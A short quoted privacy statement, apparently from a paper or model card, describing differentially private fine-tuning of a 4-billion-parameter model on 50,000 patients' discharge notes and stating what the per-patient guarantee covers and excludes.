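> We fine-tuned an open model with 4 billion weights on 50,000 discharge notes, one per patient. The guarantee is ε = 4 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ for adding or removing one patient, and it also covers the noisy test results below. The program drew every batch at random. We chose the settings using other hospitals' notes. We have released nothing else from these records. The guarantee does not cover the web text used to train the base model, or facts about one person that appear in several patients' notes.
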